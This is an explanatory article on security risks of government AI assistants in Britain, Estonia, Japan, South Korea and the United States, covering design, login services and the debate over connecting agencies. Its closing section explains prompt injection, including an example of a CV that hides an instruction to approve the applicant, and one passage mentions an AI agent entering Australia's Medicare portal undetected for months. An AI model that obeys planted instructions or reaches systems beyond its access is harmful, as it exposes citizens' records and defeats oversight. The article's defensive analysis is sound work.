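# Security risks of government AI assistants that connect many agencies and private firms

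## What a shared government assistant is and what it connects

A shared government assistant is an artificial intelligence (AI) program, or a linked network of such programs, that answers questions or carries out tasks for several public bodies. Some help the public find out how to renew a passport or claim a benefit, while others help officials draft letters, search legislation or write up meetings. Private firms usually supply part of the system, such as the AI model, the computers it runs on or the service that checks who the user is. Estonia published its vision of a linked network of AI programs in 2020. Britain opened an assistant for its main government website in spring 2026, the United States launched America.gov in September 2026, and South Korea plans to open a public service on 15 December 2026.

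Governments build these assistants because citizens otherwise have to know which office handles a problem before they can ask about it. The White House estimates that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork (ExecutiveGov, 2026). A single assistant for all the offices spares people the search for the right one, but it also gives one program access to many organizations' pages, data or systems. An attacker who can steer that program, or break into a firm behind it, may gain some of that access. How much depends on what the builders have connected, which varies widely among the assistants now running.

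### The parts of an assistant

The core of a shared government assistant is a language model, the AI program that reads text and writes the reply. On its own, the model has only what it absorbed in training, which ended on some past date. Governments need answers that match current rules, so they add retrieval, in which ordinary software searches a collection of documents for passages close to the question and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. The software can then show the user links to those passages.

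Retrieval only fetches information, so an assistant needs tools to act outside the chat. A tool is a function the assistant can call, for example to look up a record or file a form. Many tools work through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program requests data or an action from another. Engineers tend to call an assistant an "agent" once it can carry out several such steps from a single instruction. The ability to act matters more for security than how well the assistant writes, because an assistant that only fetches public pages can mislead its user, while one with tools can also change a record or send a document to the wrong place.

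Before a tool opens anyone's file, a system has to check who is asking. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to enter. Programs have credentials as well as people, and an assistant needs its own to get into an agency's database. A login service checks credentials for many websites, so people can use one account instead of dozens. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, runs a login service called Login.gov.

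An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or take something out of it. An assistant's attack surface includes the chat box, every document that retrieval can fetch, every tool, every credential and the store of past conversations. A connected body is any agency, ministry, contractor or private firm whose content, data or systems the assistant can reach, and each new one enlarges the attack surface. In a prompt injection, an attack specific to language models, the assistant treats text it reads, such as a sentence hidden in a web page, as an instruction.

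### Answers from public pages: GOV.UK Chat

The British assistant connects the least, and its builders have published the most about it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, released GOV.UK Chat to users of the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that between those dates more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The technical details come from GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record dated 7 October 2025. GDS was then testing the chatbot on at most 2,000 people for four weeks, so some details may have changed since.

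Suppose someone newly self-employed opens the app and types "How do I apply for a UTR?" (GDS's own example; a UTR is the number that identifies a taxpayer). The question travels over an encrypted connection to software that GDS runs on Amazon's cloud. The software first checks the text for patterns that match phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards. If the user had typed sixteen digits in a row, the software would have treated them as a card number, rejected the question and told the user why. The UTR question matches none of these patterns, so the software stores it in an encrypted database for 12 months.

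Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, then sorts the question into one of several predefined categories, which determines how the system responds. If official guidance can answer the question, Amazon's Titan model converts it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. GDS has already split about 100,000 GOV.UK pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 pieces and converted each piece in the same way. A search finds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. Claude receives the question and these pieces, with instructions to use only GOV.UK content and disregard its training data, and drafts an answer.

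GDS passes the draft through "another LLM" (large language model), which checks for unsuitable advice, wrong tone and poor quality. The app shows the answer, with links to the pages behind it, only if it passes. Despite the word "another", the checker is probably Claude again with different instructions, because GDS lists only two models in the whole system and the other, Titan, cannot judge prose. A second call to the same model still catches many mistakes, but wording that misleads Claude when it writes the draft might also mislead it when it checks the draft.

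Two filters deal with personal data, and neither inspects everything. The first cuts GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages to 100,000 by removing whole categories of document that are likely to name individuals, based on each document's labels. The second checks users' questions for personal data in fixed formats, so it can miss a name or an account of an illness. GDS accepts in the record that any details this filter misses will reach the model, but expects the later check to keep them out of answers. Its launch post, however, promises that the system filters out any personal information a user provides. People do offer such information unprompted. One reader commenting under that post asked for help with a visa and included lines for a passport number and an application number, both blank in the published version.

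Whenever an official publishes or edits a page, GOV.UK's publishing software automatically sends the new text to GDS's search index. This keeps answers current, but it also lets anyone who can publish on GOV.UK supply text to the model.

Even this modest design involves three outside firms. Anthropic makes the model and gave GDS advice and engineering support; Amazon provides the hosting, the search index and Titan; and Google's BigQuery holds question-and-answer data for analysis. Claude runs as a private copy inside the government's Amazon account, and GDS says that only people with access to that account can reach the data. An intruder in Anthropic's offices would therefore not automatically see what British taxpayers have asked, but one with access to the GDS account might.

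GDS named Claude Sonnet 4 in the October 2025 record, with an identifier dated May 2025, but named no model in the May 2026 launch post. A change of version since the pilot would not be surprising, because GDS does not train the model itself and only monitors changes by the supplier that could affect the service.

GOV.UK Chat has no tools that act for the user, and it doesn't make decisions, file forms or open personal records. GDS intends to add features that "give people their time back", explore a web version, and help users who need to contact a department directly. It has not said whether the chatbot will ever complete transactions.

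### A network of agency chatbots: Bürokratt

GDS put one chatbot in front of one website, while Estonia set out to link many through Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on the websites of public authorities. The economics ministry leads the project, and the Information System Authority, the state body responsible for Estonia's digital infrastructure, builds it. The network automatically directs users to the right source, so they do not need to work out which institution is responsible for their question. Bürokratt was in use in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an AI policy catalogue entry that OECD staff revised in November 2026.

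Passing a user from one system to another is a small convenience that affects security. A single team controls every step from question to answer in GOV.UK Chat. In a network, one agency's system may receive a request that has already gone through another's, and the receiving agency has to decide how far to trust it.

The plans go much further than the 22 environments. *Government Virtual Assistant Bürokratt*, a page on Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's portal for joint digital projects, describes a goal of covering all of the state's roughly 3,000 online services, and potentially private ones. A session would typically begin with a notice from the state, such as one about an approaching deadline, and would draw on the user's own data. It would run by voice, in Estonian, on any common device the user owned. The user could confirm an application, a payment, a contract or a change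 of personal details that would otherwise need a signature, and could move between public and private services without starting again.

Little of this exists yet. The Estonian ministry describes the current system as a set of chat windows through which people get information and services from public bodies. Sources differ on whether private firms are already connected. The OECD writes that public and private AI already work together as a single channel, while the Commission's portal treats private services as a possibility. Most of the 3,000 services, the payments and the contracts are still to come, more than six years after the vision paper of February 2020. The Estonians attribute some of the delay to caution.

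### Staff platforms in Japan and South Korea

Other governments have started with their own employees. Japan's Digital Agency runs Gennai, a platform that gives about 180,000 government staff access to about 40 applications, including document drafting, translation, transcription, legal research and a search of past statements in parliament. Officials had to give a separate instruction for each job until October 2026, when the agency added an agent that works through a series of jobs from one instruction, as Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform* reported. An official can upload a recording of a meeting, and the agent prepares and translates the minutes without a written prompt. It can also summarise minutes and share them within a department.

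Gennai used to produce only drafts, and an official had to pass a draft on before anyone else saw it. The agent can now share material itself, so the contents of one file can reach a group of colleagues after a single upload. The agency says no other government body has made an AI agent available on this scale.

South Korean agencies are not allowed to send internal data to outside services, including commercial AI, and few can afford the specialised chips that large models need. The interior and science ministries therefore run a shared AI platform inside the government's closed administrative network and manage the chips centrally. Central agencies and local governments can use its models through a chat window or connect their own software through an API. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's information technology arm, supplies the agent platform, FabriX. The Korean start-up Upstage added its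 language model Solar Pro 4 after releasing it in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage's Solar Pro 4 becomes available to civil servants on gov't network*. The National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, checked the security of the underlying network and cleared it.

Keeping the model inside the network stops officials from pasting confidential papers into a foreign chatbot, but it does less to control text coming in from outside. Officials use Solar Pro 4 to check draft local ordinances against national law, summarise policy documents and draft replies to complaints, which any member of the public can submit.

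The interior ministry also plans to extend OnAI, its AI platform for office work, to more than 40 central agencies by the end of 2026. Samsung SDS provides the platform's official collaboration tool, Brity Works, which combines AI search and document writing with messaging, video calls and file sharing. By the middle of the year, nine central bodies, including the finance ministry and the Financial Services Commission, had confirmed plans to adopt Brity Works, the company told The Korea Times. Civil servants can use it on their phones to approve documents or file reports while travelling. Brity Works runs on a cloud that the government shares with private partners. Samsung SDS says this cloud holds the intelligence service's highest security rating. The Korean government's AI therefore already runs in at least two environments, one closed and one that staff can reach from outside the office.

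### One entry point for transactions: America.gov

America.gov is larger in scale than the British design and, on paper, faster than the Estonian one. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026. Anyone can type a question into the search box on its opening page, such as how to book a campsite in a national park or replace a Social Security card. According to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*, it combines information from roughly 29,000 government websites and runs on two commercial language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. GSA hosts the site, and the National Design Studio, which the president set up inside the White House in August 2025, helped build it.

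Joe Gebbia, the federal chief design officer, described the assistant as "trained" on government information. But he also said that changes to agencies' websites reach it immediately, which training could not achieve, so it almost certainly relies on retrieval, like GOV.UK Chat. Unlike GOV.UK, where GDS maintains one publishing system, the assistant's sources are 29,000 websites that thousands of separate teams maintain, and text can enter the assistant through any of them.

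For now, the assistant answers questions and directs users to the relevant agency, without requiring them to sign in. A notice above the chat says the AI suppliers do not keep questions or replies. It also says the site may use a user's approximate location and may store a reply for up to two hours, labeled with a hash (a code computed from the question) instead of the question's text.

The larger plan is in Executive Order 14432, which Trump signed at the launch. The order makes America.gov the single point of entry for "covered services", meaning services that the public can use or apply for online and that have more than 100,000 users in a year. It exempts tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, along with services of the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the intelligence agencies. Because the tax exemption concerns filing, other online services of the same agency would appear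 to fall within the order if they pass the threshold. The list can also move without a new order. As National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, may add or remove services by memorandum. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.)

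Agencies must identify their covered services, connect the APIs, dashboards and digital forms that support them, and report usage to GSA and OMB. The order asks them to do so "as soon as possible", and OMB has 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to issue detailed instructions. Many older systems date from when each agency served its own users, and FedScoop's *For America.gov, the front door is only as good as the back* argues that they may lack the interfaces a government-wide portal requires. People can still use agencies' own websites, offices, phone lines and post.

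All of this depends on Login.gov, which the order directs GSA to make the authentication service for America.gov. The order also directs every agency to finish connecting to Login.gov under a separate policy from 31 August 2026, OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026). That memorandum gives agencies a year to put Login.gov on the existing websites of designated high-impact services and two years for the other public sites it covers, according to MeriTalk's *White House Requires Agencies to Use Login.gov for Public-Facing Websites*. Agencies may keep a commercial alternative where Login.gov cannot meet a need, but they must promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts. The memorandum has its own exemptions for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security systems.

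Under the order, agencies also keep their own records, and unified access must not create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a commentary on the Federal Register, objects that the order disclaims a system of records but mandates a system of identity, so a single credential could open files that remain in many separate places. The objection is sound for one person's own files, but it does not show that one stolen login would expose anyone else's. As a partial safeguard, Login.gov does not share a person's master identifier with agencies. Once the user consents, it gives each agency a different identifier and the minimum of account details.

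A shared entry point still produces its own data, such as who signed in, when, and for which agency. Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* found a small example in Login.gov's public source code. In September 2026, as part of a test of a new page design, Login.gov's developers added a random identifier that the service places in a visitor's browser before sign-in. The identifier lasts up to 20 years by default, and the developers also attached it to the service's analytics records. It belongs to Login.gov, not the chatbot, and is not a tracking system by itself, but it shows that the login layer can accumulate data that neither the agencies nor the chatbot hold.

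America.gov did not yet offer transactions in early December 2026. Mary Bati, chief information officer of the National Design Studio, said in an interview covered by FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* that Login.gov integration is a main task of the project's second phase. She said online passport applications should begin in December, and the "vast majority" of Americans should be able to apply that way by the end of 2027. The State Department will still decide the applications, and applicants will reach its systems through America.gov.

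The timetable for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, is less settled. ExecutiveGov reported that enrolment would move onto the portal later in 2026, while Biometric Update reported that people would be able to apply for, enrol in and track benefits in early 2027. At the launch, Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency responsible for Medicare, showed how a person might verify their identity once through Login.gov and pass the result to his agency, Social Security and Veterans Affairs. In another demonstration, a user sent a marriage certificate to several chosen agencies from one place. This example shows what America.gov is meant to connect better than the present search box does, because one upload would reach several agencies' systems.

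### South Korea's public service

South Korea's service for citizens, AI for All, has similar aims but different suppliers. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet on 1 December 2026 that it would open on 15 December, free of charge, with a chatbot that helps with government services such as taxes and official certificates. It will detect users' locations and offer relevant services, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. Three groups of companies are developing it, led by the telephone operators SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app.

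A chatbot that explains tax rules is close to what GOV.UK Chat already does. The government wants to go further, with agents that can interact with public institutions' computer systems and help people through administrative procedures. It later intends to combine ministries' separate AI tools into one system so that users don't have to switch between platforms. None of this was running in early December, and the minister gave the cabinet no date for the agents.

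Security is one of the government's stated reasons for building the service. President Lee Jae Myung told the same meeting that Korea needed its own public AI to prevent leaks of national data, and cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Using Korean suppliers addresses the concern about foreign control, but leaves open what happens once agents from three company groups can reach public bodies' systems. Lee also suggested that citizens might earn a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI, which would add another store of conversations to protect.

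### The cases compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026 and separates what people can use from what governments have only announced.

| Assistant | What it connects | Live | Planned only | User login | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat (UK) | About 100,000 public GOV.UK pages | Answers with links, in the GOV.UK app | Unspecified new features; possible web version | No link to personal records | Anthropic (model), Amazon (hosting, search), Google (analysis) |
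| Bürokratt (Estonia) | Chatbots in 22 public-sector service environments | Information and services by chat; routing to the right body | About 3,000 state services; payments and contracts; broader use of private services | Planned services would use personal data and replace signatures | State Information System Authority, with some private-sector AI |
| Gennai (Japan) | About 180,000 officials and about 40 applications | Drafting, translation, legal research; an agent that prepares and shares minutes | No further functions in the October announcement | Government staff only | Digital Agency; Jiji Press names no outside firm |
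| Shared staff platform (South Korea) | Central agencies and local governments, on a closed network | Chat and API access to models; legal checks, summaries, draft replies | Related OnAI programme in more than 40 central agencies by the end of 2026 | Civil servants only | Samsung SDS (platform), Upstage (model) |
| America.gov (US) | About 29,000 government websites | Answers and directions to agencies | Passport applications from December 2026; Medicare enrolment; other services with over 100,000 users | None now; Login.gov for transactions | Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's AI company (Grok); GSA hosts |
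| AI for All (South Korea) | Guidance on taxes and certificates at first | Nothing before 15 December 2026 | Chatbot at launch; later, agents that work with public bodies' systems | No login terms in the minister's announcement | Groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao |

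## Three views on connecting agencies through one assistant

Almost every government in the table plans to connect more than it has so far, and people inside and outside those governments disagree about whether it should. Some want to connect agencies through one assistant because it would be more convenient for the public and because they expect one expert team to defend it better than many small teams could. Others want agencies' systems and records to stay separate, because an attacker who broke into a joined system could reach more and later governments would be tempted to find new uses for it. A smaller group, mostly security specialists, would connect agencies but tightly restrict what the assistant can do.

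Few people fully hold any one of these positions. Several of the critics below also want better online services, and the officials who favour connecting agencies have accepted some limits on the data held centrally.

### The case for connecting

Governments divide their work into departments for legal and historical reasons that mean little to someone who has just married and needs a new name on several documents. Even before chatbots could help, officials aimed to spare people from having to understand these divisions. In 2023 Martínez, the GSA official whose team ran the older portal USA.gov, told Federal News Network that visitors "do not need to know how the government is organized". They still had to pick from a list of topics and find their way from there. A language model removes that step because people can describe their situation in their own words and let the software do the sorting.

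The America.gov team makes the same argument on a larger scale. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quoted the site's slogan on launch day, which is that it turns "29,000 websites into one". Joe Gebbia says those sites hold 800 million pages, and in Blaze News' *Trump launches new AI-powered website to streamline access to the federal government* (2026) he promises "one place to get everything done across the entire government". Even the sceptical reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, who asked about passports and Medicare, found it easier to describe the result they wanted than to work out the agency's vocabulary.

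Britain's GDS can point to the questions people asked in GOV.UK Chat's first weeks. Most were about tax, driving and benefits, which belong to three different departments, and one chat window took them all. Mary Bati of the National Design Studio said in an interview reported by FedScoop that the greatest sign of success for America.gov would be the hours it saves people at home. Those savings are still a hope. The White House's figure of 10 billion hours covers all federal paperwork, and a better America.gov would help people find forms faster but wouldn't necessarily make the forms shorter. To people who fear that the centre will become too powerful, Bati answers that the White House, GSA and her studio "don't own" the functions behind America.gov.

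Supporters argue that separate, badly designed services are a security problem as well as a nuisance. OMB argues in its Login.gov memorandum that poor online services push the public towards phone calls, office visits and paper, which cost more and are often less secure. In FedScoop's *One front door*, a former chief information security officer of a large benefits agency recalls that people who could not get through an online identity check phoned or drove to a field office. A clerk on the phone has little to go on except the caller's answers, which a thief may have bought.

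The memorandum also gives agencies 60 days to list their public websites. The former officer expects the exercise to be humbling, because few security chiefs could name every site of theirs that has a login box. A forgotten login page still accepts passwords, and perhaps nobody is updating the software behind it. Supporters would replace many such pages with one service that a full-time team watches. On its home page, *The public's one account for government*, Login.gov offers agencies such a service and promises to handle software development, security operations and customer support. GSA adds that a single account reduces the number of usernames and passwords people need. When people have many accounts, they tend to reuse passwords, so a theft from one badly run site can open accounts at several others.

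Estonia is applying the same reasoning to state computing in general. The Information System Authority, which builds Bürokratt, will merge with the State IT Centre on 1 January 2027 and take in the State Infocommunication Foundation by July 2029, according to ERR News' *Estonia to bring core public IT services under a single agency*. By the end of 2029 the enlarged authority should be running communications, infrastructure, staff computing, shared platforms and software licences across government. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, says this will put agencies under a single "cyber shield" stronger than the present one, because they will stop paying separately for similar protection and the state will put more money into the common defence.

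Pakosta also expects to employ about 50 fewer people on core IT services over three years, with most of the savings coming from other fixed costs. The merger has not yet begun, so stronger cyber defence is a forecast that depends on the government spending enough of the savings on it. The merged authority will also develop the state's approach to AI in public services, so one body will build the chatbot network, protect much of the infrastructure it runs on and guide other agencies' use of AI.

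Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October 2026 that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That is a large gain, because attackers can use a weakness until it is fixed. Infosecurity Magazine, which covered the speech, also reported that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre had used advanced AI models in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which officials then had fixed. A small agency could hardly run such a search alone. Narayan did not say how many break-ins the faster repairs had prevented. The service also does not settle whether agencies should be connected, because a central team can look for weaknesses in many agencies' systems without joining those systems to each other.

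A common government login also has backers who distrust the present administration. Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, two Democratic senators, objected when the Treasury began to require ID.me, a private identity-checking company, for access to its savings bond website. They wrote that people should not have to give a company sensitive details when the government runs a secure alternative, Login.gov, and listed its merits, including fraud prevention and in-person identity checks at post offices. FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* also includes the company's reply that it has outperformed the alternatives, passes on only what the Treasury site needs and never sells or shares biometric data. The IRS accepts both logins, and in January it gave ID.me a contract worth more than $1 billion without competition. The senators were writing about a login, and their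 support for Login.gov does not commit them to an assistant built on it.

The remaining argument for connecting agencies is that staff and citizens may turn to other tools if the state offers them nothing. Speakers on a panel at ITAPA, a Slovak conference on technology in public administration, described officials entering internal documents and personal data into public chatbots, often run outside the European Union. IT departments call the use of unapproved tools "shadow IT". Slovakia's interior ministry forbids using generative AI on internal data in principle and restricts access to such tools from its network. The panel warned that staff would get round these rules on private devices unless the state also offered common methods, testing and oversight.

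The best-known American example is from the summer of 2025, when Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks. Politico revealed this on 27 January 2026. The uploads set off security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether they had exposed federal information. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes this account to four of the department's officials. The documents were sensitive but not classified.

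CISA did not dispute that its director had used ChatGPT. Its spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said he had permission "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited" (Hansen, *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*). The agency blocks ChatGPT by default but had given some employees temporary exceptions. Accounts of the dates differ. One puts his last use in mid-July, while Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August. On 5 February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked CISA for copies of the documents and the full findings of the review. He also wanted to know whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files.

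Supporters of shared government AI conclude that bans fail even among senior officials, and that staff need a tool that keeps documents inside government. GSA now offers one, USAi, which lets federal agencies try out AI models for free, and South Korea's closed platform serves the same purpose. But the CISA case only partly supports this argument. Gottumukkala had an exception to the ban, so he did not evade it. A chatbot run by a single agency for its own staff would also have kept those files inside government just as well as one shared by forty agencies. To justify a common tool for all agencies, supporters have to rely on cost and the shortage of experts.

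### The case for keeping agencies apart

Opponents first argue that connecting agencies would let an attacker gain more from a single break-in. A thief who has someone's Medicare number can do much more harm if he also has that person's passport and Social Security numbers. Three agencies now hold those numbers, each collected for a different purpose and protected under different rules, so a thief has to break in more than once to get them all.

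Senator Brian Schatz's office made an early version of this argument in a U.S. Senate letter (2025) to officials at GSA and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Trump had created. Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, had read reports of a planned site called AI.gov, with a chat assistant for federal staff, a link to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a console for tracking agencies' use of them. This was probably the project that GSA later launched as USAi. Schatz warned that removing barriers to data-sharing could weaken protections at agencies with "different, specific mandates". He listed the same three numbers and described harms ranging from identity theft to the loss of benefits. People who fear exposure may also stop asking for help they are entitled to, and a count of stolen records would not include that harm.

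Schatz acknowledged that AI could improve public services and did not ask GSA to drop the project. He asked how GSA would monitor the system after launch, what safeguards would apply if AI wrote some of its code, and whether free trials from AI companies would leave the government dependent on them. He gave the officials six days to reply.

Critics also doubt that a central team will be as good as its supporters assume. Former federal web developers and design experts told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that spreading the National Design Studio's early approach across government could compromise the security of Americans' personal data. They also worried about breaches of disability law. Their complaint is about one office, and a better team could address it. Still, a central team's mistake can affect everyone, not just the users of one small agency.

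President Trump conceded something similar at the launch of America.gov. The New Republic's *Trump Casually Admits His New AI Tool Can Probably Be Hacked* reported that he said the site could not "in theory" be hacked, then added that "they always figure a way". This aside is not evidence about the site's defences, but the critics' approach follows from taking it seriously. Anyone who expects a break-in sooner or later will want each system to hold as little data as possible.

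The second argument is legal. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an American agency generally needs a person's written consent to share a record about them, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. The America.gov order keeps this rule. Biometric Update reports that the order gives no one outside the agency where a record originated any access beyond what the Act or other law already permits. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect practical questions under the Act once people reach many agencies through one interface, and they advise firms that supply login, data matching or hosting to follow these questions.

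Critics point to how fast the surrounding rules have changed. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to open all their unclassified records to officials whom he or the agency heads designate, to find waste, fraud and abuse. According to FedScoop's *Trump orders full access to agency data for designated officials*, agencies had 30 days to rescind or modify internal guidance that hindered data sharing within or between them. In the order, Trump also claimed "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the Privacy Act remained in force, but agencies' guidance had also helped keep records separate.

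The U.S. Senate letter cites this order, along with reports that DOGE was building a single central database. People had given those records to separate agencies for separate reasons, and nobody asked their permission to combine the records. On this view, a later order could undo the America.gov order's promise to leave records where they are. Once the connections exist, a later government can also use them for new purposes with much less effort than building them would take.

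The dispute over Login.gov's browser identifier is a small, concrete example of this worry. Login.gov's developers added the identifier on 4 September 2026 for their test of a new page design. Biometric Update's *Login.gov adds persistent browser ID as government pushes universal federal sign-on* reports that the analytics records carrying it can also include the visitor's internet address, the page they came from, and details of their browser and device.

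On 12 September a member of the public asked on GitHub, where Login.gov publishes its code, whether the 20-year lifetime was intentional, which privacy assessment covered the identifier, and why the service created one even when the experiment showed nobody the new design. GSA's latest published assessment of Login.gov was dated 10 March, nearly six months before the code. Visitors who switch back to the old design also keep the identifier.

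GSA had published no substantive reply by 16 September, and the query was still open when Biometric Update reported on the subject again after America.gov's launch. By then, a Login.gov developer had reviewed and approved the related code for switching back to the old design, without changing how the identifier works. In the code, Login.gov uses the identifier to remember that a browser has opted out of the new design, so deleting it would also erase the visitor's choice. That would explain why the service keeps an identifier, but hardly why it needs one for 20 years or copies it into analytics records.

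Login.gov's privacy statement describes its website analytics as aggregated and anonymised. Records that hold both an internet address and a lasting identifier do not fit that description well. However, nothing in the code links the identifier to a named person, users can delete it along with their other cookies, and no one alleges misuse. Login.gov also deserves credit for publishing its code, which allowed an outsider to raise the matter eight days after the identifier first appeared.

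GSA is considering something more far-reaching. On 24 August it asked companies for technology that recognises a returning device even if the user has deleted cookies, browsed privately or hidden their internet address. GSA wants it to combat fraud, which it describes as growing in "sophistication and volume" (Will, 2026, *Login-dot-gov explores more device fingerprinting to combat fraud, AI agents and bots*). It also asked whether the government could export all the resulting identifiers and risk scores for its own "pattern-of-life" analysis (Biometric Update, *Login.gov explores persistent device fingerprinting to strengthen fraud detection*). These are draft requirements and may change.

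Both sides can cite this plan. A central login service can detect one laptop opening accounts in fifty names, which fifty separate agencies might miss. But to do this, it must also keep a history of honest users' devices, and an intruder could learn a good deal from that history.

America.gov's privacy promises are also hard to reconcile with the government's plans for the site. MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform* reported Trump's statement that the site would not collect or store personal information and that conversations would disappear when users leave. That is plausible for a chatbot that only answers questions, but the government also wants it to handle Medicare enrolment and passport applications, which require personal data. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* found no explanation on the site of how it would keep these promises while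 offering those services.

Another objection from critics concerns who controls the answers. The TechRadar reviewer cites an Associated Press report that some of America.gov's early answers about the 2020 election, presidential term limits and climate change later changed. The reviewer does not call this a security problem, and a new service will naturally adjust its replies, but the changes show how easily the operator of a single assistant can alter what the whole public reads. An intruder with the operator's access could alter advice about benefits or voting in the same way, and users would not have another agency's version in front of them to compare.

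### The case for connecting with restrictions

Some security specialists think the debate about connecting agencies should focus instead on the permissions and connections that people grant an assistant. The ITAPA panel considered an office that runs a language model on its own premises but lets it browse the web and read internal files. The panelists thought this office was just as exposed as if the model ran elsewhere. Security engineers have long followed a rule called least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Under this rule, an assistant that renews passports could submit the signed-in user's form and do nothing else. It could not read another applicant's file, however someone worded the request.

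Those who take this view also want to be able to see what an assistant is doing and stop it. Neal Swaelens, head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that months had passed before anyone detected and disclosed an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal. He wants organizations to monitor agents while they run. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login software, called on the British government to consider kill switches. Both men's companies stand to gain from such rules, but officials have reached similar conclusions. GSA's draft requirements for Login.gov would let it approve some outside AI agents and block others, limit how often they make requests and log what they do, according to Biometric Update.

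This position agrees with supporters of connection about most of the convenience and with critics about most of the dangers. Its drawbacks are that an assistant with very few powers saves people little time, and that every new service creates pressure to add another power. It also relies on limits that work even when someone is trying to get past them.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how far one compromise would spread. Supporters of connection emphasize that agencies keep their own records even when they share one assistant, and that Login.gov gives each agency a different identifier for the same person. Critics point to what the agencies would share, such as the login service, hosting and suppliers. An attacker who took over today's America.gov chatbot might reach little beyond public pages and the conversations of people using it at the time. That attacker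 might reach far more once Medicare and passport services are added, depending on which credentials the assistant holds and which agencies accept them.

Of the three views, connecting agencies with restrictions depends most on whether the restrictions hold. An instruction to ignore other people's files works only if the model follows it, while access controls in a database can block those files whatever the model does. If builders rely mainly on instructions and attackers can get around them, the restricted assistant is no safer than the one its critics fear. The case for keeping agencies apart becomes much weaker if ordinary software enforces the limits and they withstand attack.

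The views also assume different attackers. Fraudsters want refunds and benefits, and a well-staffed login service can stop many of them by detecting the same stolen identity at several agencies. A state cyber unit, meaning a hacking group that belongs to a government or works on its orders, may want the records themselves or lasting access to the system, and it can spend months trying to break in at one point. Centralising therefore looks wise if the main threat is thousands of small thefts, and riskier if it is a patient attacker seeking one large set of records.

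The parties also disagree about what testing can prove. The former security officer writing in FedScoop welcomes a change in federal policy from proving that a safeguard exists to proving that it works, and praises OMB for telling agencies to track how many people pass identity checks, how many give up and how long the checks take. Those figures measure how well the service works for people who use it as intended, but attackers look for cases that nobody tested. Results from before launch may also be out of date, because suppliers replace the model and agencies connect new tools.

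## How a hidden instruction can pass from one agency to another

A language model cannot reliably tell instructions from text it is only supposed to read, so no supplier can guarantee that an assistant will obey only its operators. Telling the assistant to stay out of other people's files is therefore not enough. Anyone who can get text to the model has some chance of directing it, and in a shared assistant that text may enter through one agency and take effect in another.

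### Why models mistake text for orders

Websites had a related weakness long before chatbots. Many keep records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a website lets visitors search by surname. Badly written software inserts whatever a visitor types into an SQL command and sends that command to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name changes the command, and may get back every record in the table. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old. Engineers can prevent it with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never runs anything entered as a surname.

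A language model has no such reserved place. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model only ever predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. In a government assistant, that text usually combines the operator's instructions, the passages that retrieval found, the output of any tools and the user's question. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the model processes the marks as more text, so they make some replies more likely than others without ruling any out.

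In his example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a hidden instruction to approve the application. The model should treat this instruction as data because it is part of the CV, but it receives the instruction in the same form as the recruiter's request and may follow it.

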